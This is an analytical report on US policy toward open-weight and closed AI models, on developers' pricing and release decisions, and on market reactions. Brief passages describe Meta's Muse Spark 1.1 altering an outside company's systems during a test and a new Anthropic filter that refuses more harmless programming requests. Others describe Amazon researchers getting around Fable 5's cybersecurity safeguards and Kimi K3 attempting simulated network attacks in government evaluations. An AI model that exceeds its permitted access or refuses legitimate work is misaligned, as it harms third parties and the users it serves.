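Without a new law, the government's most useful tool is probably the one the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. A 2019 executive order lets the department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control, and the department's rules count using the technology as a transaction. In June 2024 the department barred Kaspersky from selling to new American customers and, starting in late September, from sending updates to existing ones. Existing customers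 could keep using the software without penalty.

Downloaded weights keep working without updates, whereas antivirus software quickly becomes useless. An order that copied the Kaspersky one exactly would therefore cut off new versions of a model but leave old copies in use. The 2019 order also rests on the emergency-powers act, so a company could raise the same objection about informational materials.

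Governments are freest to restrict a model when they are the customer. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reported in June that the US government had named Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, a Chinese military company. The Pentagon can't buy from companies with this designation, but a private American firm can still run Qwen. An official warning doesn't prohibit anyone from using a model, but a bank that ignores one will have to justify that decision if the model causes harm.

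### The brief control on closed weights

The United States came closest to a general control on weights with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Besides setting chip quotas, the rule created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, a category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about two thirds of that number of operations, and training Kimi K2.5 about one seventeenth.

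The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export these weights to China, Russia or other countries under an arms embargo. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also made it a warning sign for cloud companies if a customer from certain countries wanted to rent computing power to train such a model.

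The rule did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even above the threshold, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This made some sense, because an adversary gains little by stealing a model worse than one it can download. But it also meant that a sufficiently powerful open release, no matter who published it, could free closed models from control.

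The control never had much practical effect. BIS gave up on enforcing the rule in the same month that companies were due to comply, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes. Formal repeal was slower. BIS announced plans to rescind parts of the rule, then sent the White House a new final rule in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). After a decision by Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

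### Attempts at a ban

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader measure in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company widely known in the United States. His bill would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Downloading a DeepSeek model would probably have counted as an import. Congress did not pass the bill.

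Trump administration officials considered narrower measures later that year. Sources told Axios about four:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory about the threat from Chinese developers.
- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
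- The Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. The hosting order could have amounted to a ban, because a cloud company can hardly guarantee the security of a model it didn't train.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

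When Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban in July, some opponents of a ban had left the White House. Officials then favoured banning specific models over a blanket ban, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A targeted ban is easier to defend because the government can point to tests of a particular model. But it is also easier to get around, because developers often retrain open models and publish the results under new names. Officials would have to decide how much retraining turns a banned model into a different one.

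The administration's next step favoured open models. In the summer it finalised a voluntary safety review for frontier models, which leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. In October, Zhou found that the government had put no open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

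Congress remained worried, and in November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay about $5 billion to remove it. The report's first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models are running.

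In early December 2026, no federal law or order stopped a private American company from downloading, hosting or using a Chinese open-weight model.

### How much could a ban stop?

A ban on an existing model would come after people had already copied it. At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in just over three hours. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

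MacCarthy disagrees, because users have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can apply to all of these. Gun and copyright laws deter many people even though others break them. MacCarthy thinks outlawing a model would push it underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models and would ban only those that fail a safety assessment. Banned models could still be available in other countries, so MacCarthy wants the United States to cooperate with China on enforcement.

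The cost of hardware supports MacCarthy's argument, at least for the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them just to hold K3, and those cost more than half a million dollars. Most customers will use K3 through a hosting company, which regulators can easily find. Small models are much harder to control, because one with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes of memory and runs on a good laptop.

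Large companies can run big models privately too, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that much current use of Chinese models is hard to track. But a listed company or a bank has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it. Most such companies would probably obey a ban even if the government had little chance of catching them.

The users a ban misses may be the most important for national security, but they matter much less to the leaders' revenue. A criminal with a private copy of K3 was unlikely to become a major OpenAI customer. A ban that did little to stop hackers could therefore still change the leaders' incentives. In the earlier example of a $2.6 billion upgrade, a ban covering only half the customers was enough to make the upgrade profitable.

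The real effect would be smaller if the ban covered only Chinese models, because some customers would switch to open-weight models from Nvidia, Reflection AI or Mistral. Even with a US ban, the leaders would face the same competition for foreign customers.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government could act much faster against a closed model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

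At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied in every country. It also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with them as a "deemed export". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

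Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model.

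Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what led to the order. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. The administration said that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to take them seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

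Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company without first writing a general rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department act when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

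Mayer Brown considered the order unprecedented in several ways. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also long held that access over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Lutnick also applied a provision about particular countries to all foreigners worldwide.

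One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for the order's legal and factual basis. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

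Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove, and Lutnick could change it at any time. The order still covered Fable 5, which remained unavailable even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

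The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter, under which Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

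In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon had found more than 99% of the time, but the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

### Did the government single out the riskier model?

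Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. If this result is right, the government shut down a closed model over an ability that a model anyone could download for free also had.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although the House members had asked the same question. The comparison also omits a reason to treat Fable 5 differently. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, so a broader bypass of its safeguards could have exposed much more dangerous abilities, whereas Kimi K2.7 has no comparable hidden abilities. Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a bypass that broad.

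British and American government tests of Kimi K3, published in July, show how large that reserve can be. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models achieved it about 20 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

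A government worried about misuse has reasons to control both the more capable closed models and a weaker open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. In 2026, however, it could quickly and effectively control only the closed ones.

### Does the law reward publishing?

The June order worked because Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, a letter three days later would have come too late, because the weights would already have been public and apparently outside the export rules.

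The federal safety review seems to have a similar gap. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the review leaves out open-weight models, publishing the weights would exempt 1.2 from it.

These rules favour publication and may lead developers to publish, but there is no direct evidence that any developer has released weights to avoid a licence. A leading developer would lose a lot of revenue by publishing, since any cloud company could then sell access to its best model. The Commerce Department might also intervene by letter before the weights were published. The legal advantage matters more to a trailing American developer that earns little from its closed model and was already considering giving it away.

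The review could also shorten a leader's head start. Under a June 2 executive order, developers can offer a frontier model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. If a leader is three months ahead and waits the full 30 days, it has two months to sell the model before a follower that skips the review catches up. The leader loses less time if the government's tests overlap with its own.

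### Less certain revenue

A sudden control also makes it harder to predict what a new model will earn. The leader in the first example spends $3 billion on a training run and earns $1 billion a month for four months, for a profit of $1 billion. A 19-day shutdown, about as long as Fable 5's, would cut that profit by roughly $0.6 billion, to $0.4 billion. With a one-in-four chance that the government would permanently shut the model down on its release day, the expected profit would be zero.

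OpenAI was affected too. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called unpredictable American policy bad for investors, and Bove thought the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plans to go public. These are commentators' judgments, and nobody has measured how much the episode reduced investment. The episode didn't stop Anthropic, whose Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison in December.

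The threat of a shutdown could make developers more careful, but only if care makes a shutdown less likely. Suppose two extra weeks of testing cost the leader in the example $0.5 billion in sales but remove all risk of a permanent shutdown. The testing is worthwhile if that risk is above 12.5% without it. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had doubled the staff working on its safeguards and tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, AISI and others, but the order still came. A developer could conclude that more testing would not have helped or, if it believes the administration's account, that it should respond faster when officials complain.

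A control on sales also comes after the risky training run. Chatham House argues that restricting models just before release doesn't slow frontier development. By then, the developer has paid for the run and can still use the model in its own research, unless the restriction also covers its employees. In race models such as Gan's, where developers compete for a prize that doesn't depend on sales, a ban on selling the latest AI model would do little to reduce the pressure to race.

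Controls on closed models can also help their open-weight competitors. In early June, the European Union obtained access to Mythos 5 after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch", according to Sobhan. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one way for other countries to protect themselves, though they consider this option more politically exposed than is commonly assumed. A foreign company can keep running weights it already downloaded, whatever Washington decides, but it depends on someone publishing the next version.

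## What did leading developers do when open rivals came close?

Two open-weight models have come close enough to the frontier to alarm investors: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the race models, leaders would hurry in response, and according to the argument about profits, they would earn less and invest less. After R1, OpenAI promised to bring releases forward and later published an open-weight model. After K3, the leading American developers cut prices. These were quick decisions about models that were mostly finished. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead and seldom publish their budgets, so both episodes are much weaker evidence about the next runs.

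### Earlier releases after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, it reasoned in writing before answering, but it was free and users could read its reasoning. A week later, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day. On January 28, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote "we will pull up some releases" in a post reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*.

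It is hard to tell which releases Altman meant. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31, but that was on schedule, since Altman had said on January 17 that it was about two weeks away. BGR expected the larger o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. In February, Altman planned to make o3 part of GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed this in April, and OpenAI released o3 on the 16th, almost four months before GPT-5. Customers got o3 sooner than under the February plan, but Altman said he changed the plan because combining the models had proved difficult.

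The list of major releases in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) gives a rough industry-wide count. Leading developers released two closed models in the 90 days before R1 and five in the 90 days after. They released three in the same months of 2024, so some of the increase may be seasonal or part of a general acceleration. Developers had probably begun training most of the five before R1 appeared, so R1 could have changed when they released these models but could hardly have changed the models' size.

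Mowshowitz credits DeepSeek's free app with forcing other developers to show their models' reasoning and to release models and features sooner. Showing the reasoning had a drawback for the leaders, because reasoning is what followers most want for distillation.

Safety testing seems to have become shorter in the same period. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months, and that some testers had less than a week for o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. The newspaper linked the change to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. The shorter testing supports the race models' prediction that pressure reduces caution, but R1 was at most one source of that pressure. In the same month, OpenAI published the clause about rivals' safeguards in its *Preparedness Framework*.

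### OpenAI's own open-weight model

Three days after the post about releases, Altman answered a question on Reddit about publishing weights. In the full answer, which Willison reproduced, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy, but that some colleagues disagreed and it was not the company's highest priority.

OpenAI took six months to act on this. It announced an open-weight reasoning model on March 31, 2025, and postponed it in June because of what it described as an unexpected technical breakthrough. On July 12, days before the new date, Altman postponed it again for more safety tests, ActuIA reported. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model for misuse in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version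 fell short of the "High" level in its safety framework.

The second delay shows that a leading developer under pressure can still postpone a release to run tests. The delay cost OpenAI little revenue because it was giving the model away, and it had a strong reason to test first because it could not recall the weights once they were released. The pressure to hurry is much stronger for a closed model that brings in most of a company's revenue.

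Gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* describes it as a response to Chinese competition in particular. But OpenAI did not release the weights of its best model, GPT-5, which came out two days later.

Altman had considered an open release long before DeepSeek became a serious rival. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, made public in a lawsuit and quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on a home computer. He wanted to do this before the start-up Stability AI did, and expected the release to discourage similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

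Years before K3, Altman, the head of a leading developer, was already claiming that free models deter investment. But he expected a free model to hurt newcomers that had nothing better to sell, whereas Ball and Lambert expect it to hurt OpenAI and Anthropic. A leader could therefore weaken its followers and keep its own lead by publishing an older model, and a ban on publishing weights would remove that option.

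After K3, American companies again promised more open models. In early August 2026, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller version of its closed Muse Spark, and said the weights were "coming soon", according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* by the analyst firm RedMonk. Before publishing those weights, Meta announced a newer version and said its weights would come soon too. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all. Scientific American noted that OpenAI and Google still kept their most capable systems closed.

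### Price cuts after Kimi K3

The day before K3 came out, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that OpenAI was already considering a 75% fee cut for its flagship software to counter both Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models. Over the next six weeks, each of the three leading American developers made its models cheaper or cancelled a planned price increase.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
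|---|---|---|
| July 20 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | Becomes a permanent part of the more expensive subscriptions |
| July 24 | Anthropic's Opus 5 | New model close to Fable 5 at half the price |
| July 30 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | Output falls from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens |
| July 30 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | Output falls from $15 to $12 |
| August 13 | Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | New model at half its predecessor's price until January 2027 |
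| August 21 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Output falls from $30 to $20 for three months |
| August | Anthropic's Sonnet 5 | Anthropic cancels a 50% increase planned for September 1 |

The Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026) reported the August changes. The July 30 cuts came three weeks after OpenAI introduced the models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that developers often wait months before cutting prices, and that Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify theirs.

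*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the price cuts, attributes them to efficiency and does not mention open-weight rivals. It reports that serving the model costs 20% less and that token generation is over 15% more efficient. If these are separate savings, they reduce the cost per token by about 30%. That would cover the 20% price cut for Terra but not the 80% cut for Luna, the cheapest of the three models and the most exposed to competition from free ones. OpenAI mentions other savings without giving figures, so efficiency may explain the rest, or the company may have accepted a smaller profit on Luna.

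American rivals probably mattered at least as much as K3. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions. Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) credits the decision to keep it mainly to GPT-5.6 Sol and possibly, to a lesser extent, K3. The Decoder presented Opus 5 as a response to both Sol and the Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that customers had complained about how many tokens Fable 5 used. Anthropic therefore had a reason to offer a cheaper model even without a rival.

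Chinese developers, by contrast, moved toward higher prices. Moonshot charged more than three and a half times as much for K3's output as for its predecessor's, and DeepSeek, which had recently cut its prices by 75%, warned customers of a large increase. After OpenAI's August cut, K3's output cost only a quarter less per token than Sol's. Taboga reported that K3 cost 29% less than Sol for a complete set of tests, but at prices from before OpenAI cut Sol's input price by a fifth and its output price by a third. Those cuts would lower Sol's bill for the tests by between a fifth and a third, which would leave K3 somewhere between 11% cheaper and about 6% more expensive. The two models therefore probably ended up costing about the same.

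Huxiu attributes the Chinese price increases partly to developers' need for money to build data centres, and K3 had already overwhelmed Moonshot's computers. If a chip shortage contributed to the increases, export controls reduced the price pressure on American leaders without delaying any models.

### What the price cuts did to the next run

Lower prices affect whether a developer can pay for a new model. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar describes a cycle in which revenue from customers helps pay for the next generation of research and infrastructure. She also lists revenue among the evidence OpenAI uses to make investment decisions. This supports Lambert's argument that lower profits slow a leader down, although Friar expects cheaper models to attract enough extra work to pay for more investment.

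How the price cuts affect revenue depends on how much more customers buy. After an 80% price cut, use of Luna has to grow fivefold to bring in the same revenue. Use of Terra has to grow by 25%, and use of Sol's output by 50%. Growth on this scale is possible, given that OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. But serving the extra tokens costs money, so equal revenue may still mean less profit.

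The extra use also takes computing power. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to scale back training to keep Fable 5 in its subscriptions. A developer that moves chips from training to serving customers delays its next model, at least until it can buy more chips. Competition for customers can therefore slow AI development, an effect missing from Gan's model.

There is little evidence on how cautious leading developers were after K3. Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3, too soon for K3 to have prompted the training. Google was reportedly delaying a flagship model that same week. OpenAI paused training that summer in response to the Hugging Face break-in, not K3. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, before K3 was public, so that decision wasn't a response to K3 either.

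### How much business has moved?

By one count cited by RedMonk, Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of companies' token use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in summer 2026. Their share elsewhere is probably lower, since OpenRouter's customers switch models easily.

A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models priced 70 to 90% below equally capable closed ones. If that discount applied to the 63% of tokens, and the rest all went to closed models, open-weight models would receive 15 to 34% of spending.

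| Model | Price of one million output tokens, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | $50 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $15 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | $0.87 |

The prices come from Fortune, as cited in ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. A customer who switches from Fable 5 to V4-Pro saves 98%, but V4-Pro is a weaker model.

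User counts show a different pattern. Friar wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI's models reached more than a billion active users and over two million businesses. A person who asks a chatbot a few questions a day uses little text, measured in tokens, while a program that works on its own for hours can use millions of tokens. Within OpenAI, such work accounted for 99.8% of weekly output tokens. A few thousand software developers could therefore change the token shares on OpenRouter while most ordinary users keep using the same chatbot.

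Companies seem to move routine work first. DoorDash, a delivery company, uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for lighter ones, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026). Cursor, which makes programming software, estimated that building a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with the work split between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anthropic would still have earned something from the split job, but at most 13% of what OpenAI would have earned from the GPT-5.5 one.

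Companies keep paying for leading models for difficult work because those models do better on harder tests. RedMonk found that Opus 5 came first and K3 tenth on version 2 of the Vals Index, which measures longer practical tasks. K3 was third on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, about 12% behind Opus 4.8. RedMonk nevertheless thinks it matters more whether open-weight models are good enough for ordinary work, and that they became good enough between April and July 2026.

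An investor quoted by Axios predicted that open-weight models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% that might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. If every request used the same number of tokens and a closed model cost 50 times as much as an open one, the largest difference mentioned in the article, closed developers would still receive 72% of spending. At K3's price instead, they would receive 15%. In both cases they would have lost 95% of their earlier sales, and total requests would have to grow twentyfold for them to recover.

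The remaining 5% is the hardest work, so a leading developer that can no longer charge much for routine answers has to earn its money from tasks that only the best models can do. This gives it a reason to train a more capable model, consistent with the escape-competition effect. But losing routine work also leaves it with less money for its next training run, so the movement of customers alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

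### What share prices showed after K3

Technology shares fell sharply on July 17, the day after K3's launch. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most advanced AI chips, fell about 7% even though it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, whose shares many investors treat as a bet on OpenAI, fell 9%, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell 2.8%, the Taipei index 6.5% and the Tokyo index 4%.

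K3 was only one of several possible causes. Fortune noted that chip shares were already falling when it appeared. In the same week, South Korea's main index had risen 6.2% on one day and fallen 6.4% and 8.9% on two others, and oil prices were climbing. An index of chipmakers lost about 10% over the week, but K3 came out on Thursday, so part of that loss must have come earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 4% on launch day, but reports of Google's delayed model also came out that day, according to KRDO.

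It is also unclear what a fall in chip shares implies about training. Nvidia's shares could fall because investors expect fewer large training runs, less need for chips to serve customers, or more risk. Investors feared that efficient Chinese models would reduce the need for expensive chips. But an analyst quoted by MarketWatch pointed out that running K3 well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack, so a popular open-weight model can also create demand for chips.

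American shares quickly recovered their losses after R1, and technology companies kept building data centres. This suggests that investors overreacted at first, though shares might have risen further without R1.

### What bond markets did around 47 releases

Because a single launch can coincide with other events, Björkegren examined 47 major releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. The open-weight models came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. Björkegren excluded Moonshot's and Z.ai's releases, judging them less important for English-speaking users at the time.

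The main measure is the yield on US government bonds, the yearly return an investor gets by buying one at its current price. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer in the distant future, or who expect a catastrophe, have less reason to save, so they lend less and yields rise. In an earlier study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell by a total of about 1.5 percentage points around model releases in 2023 and 2024, mostly of closed models.

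Björkegren follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Many of these periods overlap. OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 two days apart, for instance, so almost every day near one is also near the other. To separate them, the study assumes that the effects of different releases add up. On a day that falls *s* days from an open release and *u* days from a closed one, the change in yield is:

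Δ*y* = α*ₛ* + β*ᵤ* + μ + ε

Here α*ₛ* is the average effect of an open release on day *s*, β*ᵤ* is the average effect of a closed release on day *u*, μ is the general trend and ε is everything else. The total change for each type of release is the sum of its 31 daily effects. The table shows it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Length of bond | Around open-weight releases | Around closed releases | Difference |
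|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −4.5 | −9.8 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | +11.6 | −19.8 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | +12.8 | −19.5 | 32.3 |
| 20 years | +12.3 | −17.7 | 30.0 |
| 30 years | +12.8 | −17.6 | 30.4 |

Long-term yields rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones. For bonds of five years or more, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The rise around open-weight releases alone is less certain, since it would arise by chance 6 to 13% of the time. When Björkegren combined both types, the total effect was close to zero.

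Corporate bonds with terms above three years moved similarly. For 30-year inflation-protected government bonds, the difference was smaller, at 15 to 18 basis points, so much of the movement came from expected inflation. The dollar strengthened around open releases and weakened around closed ones.

Share prices are the most direct test of whether open-weight models lower the value of leading developers, but they gave the weakest result. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, Google and Amazon did slightly better around open-weight releases, and the S&P 500 index did about the same around both. Many of these differences could not be distinguished from chance.

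Björkegren tested the bond result by comparing it with 5,000 random draws of dates, leaving out releases, using periods of 5 and 30 days, and controlling for other economic news. The difference between open and closed releases usually remained, though it lost statistical significance in some of the smaller samples. The rise around open releases often became hard to distinguish from the trend. Björkegren also found that the study's 95% confidence intervals are slightly too narrow, containing the true value only 91 or 92% of the time.

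The study gives little support to the idea that open-weight models deter investment. Yields rose after open releases, whereas they would tend to fall if investors expected companies to build fewer data centres and so borrow less. Björkegren offers several possible explanations. Open-weight models may let many more companies invest in AI, which would increase the demand for money. Investors may expect faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. Or open and closed developers may happen to release models at different times relative to other market news. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

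In Taylor's model, an open-weight release affects a leader's next upgrade once it overtakes what the leader already sells, so releases close to the frontier should have the largest effect. Björkegren found no consistent difference between releases near the frontier and those far behind it, or between Chinese and other open-weight releases. But with only 23 open releases, a moderate difference would be easy to miss.

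Even if open-weight releases caused the entire change in government bond yields, the direct cost to a developer would be small. A company that borrowed $10 billion for 30 years after a typical open release would pay about $13 million more a year in interest. That extra interest would hardly affect a developer's decision to start a training run costing billions. Investors' doubts about a particular company could raise its borrowing costs much more, but government bond yields don't measure those doubts.

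### Has total investment slowed?

Spending on AI kept growing after both episodes. Two weeks after R1's release, Alphabet announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. By July 2026, the largest cloud companies were on course to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November 2026 that they were also on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds. Some Chinese followers were investing heavily too. According to Huxiu, ByteDance's capital spending could reach $70 billion in 2026.

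Growth has slowed in percentage terms. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. But the rate had been roughly the same since 2024, so the slowdown began before R1. A lower growth rate can also still mean a larger increase. If sales grow sixfold from 1 unit, they rise by 5 units that year. If they then grow 2.5-fold a year, they rise by 9 units the next year and 22.5 the year after.

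Investment grew enormously with R1 and K3 on the market, but it might have grown even faster without open-weight models. The totals don't show whether these models deter spending, because nobody observed the same years without them.

Chip sales also combine cloud companies' spending on training models with their spending on serving customers, including customers of open-weight models. If OpenAI postponed a training run because of K3, but cloud companies bought more chips to run K3, total sales could rise even though the deterrent worked as Ball described. A chip shortage would also hide the effect. When manufacturers can sell everything they make, a drop in one developer's demand lets another buyer have the chips sooner, and total sales stay the same.

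The bonds are just as hard to interpret. Companies may borrow because they expect AI to be very profitable, or because their profits no longer cover what they want to build. Lower profit margins, the first effect Lambert describes, would lead companies with good credit to borrow more.

A better test would compare planned spending on training alone before and after an open-weight release that surprised the market, both at companies that depend on selling access to models and at companies that don't. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had each planned to double their training budgets over the following year but then increased them by only 60%, while Google, which has advertising income, still doubled its budget. The 40-percentage-point gap would be evidence of deterrence. If Google's budget also grew by only 60%, a chip shortage or higher interest rates would be a more likely explanation. Developers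 don't usually publish training budgets separately from the cost of serving customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have to disclose more once they go public.

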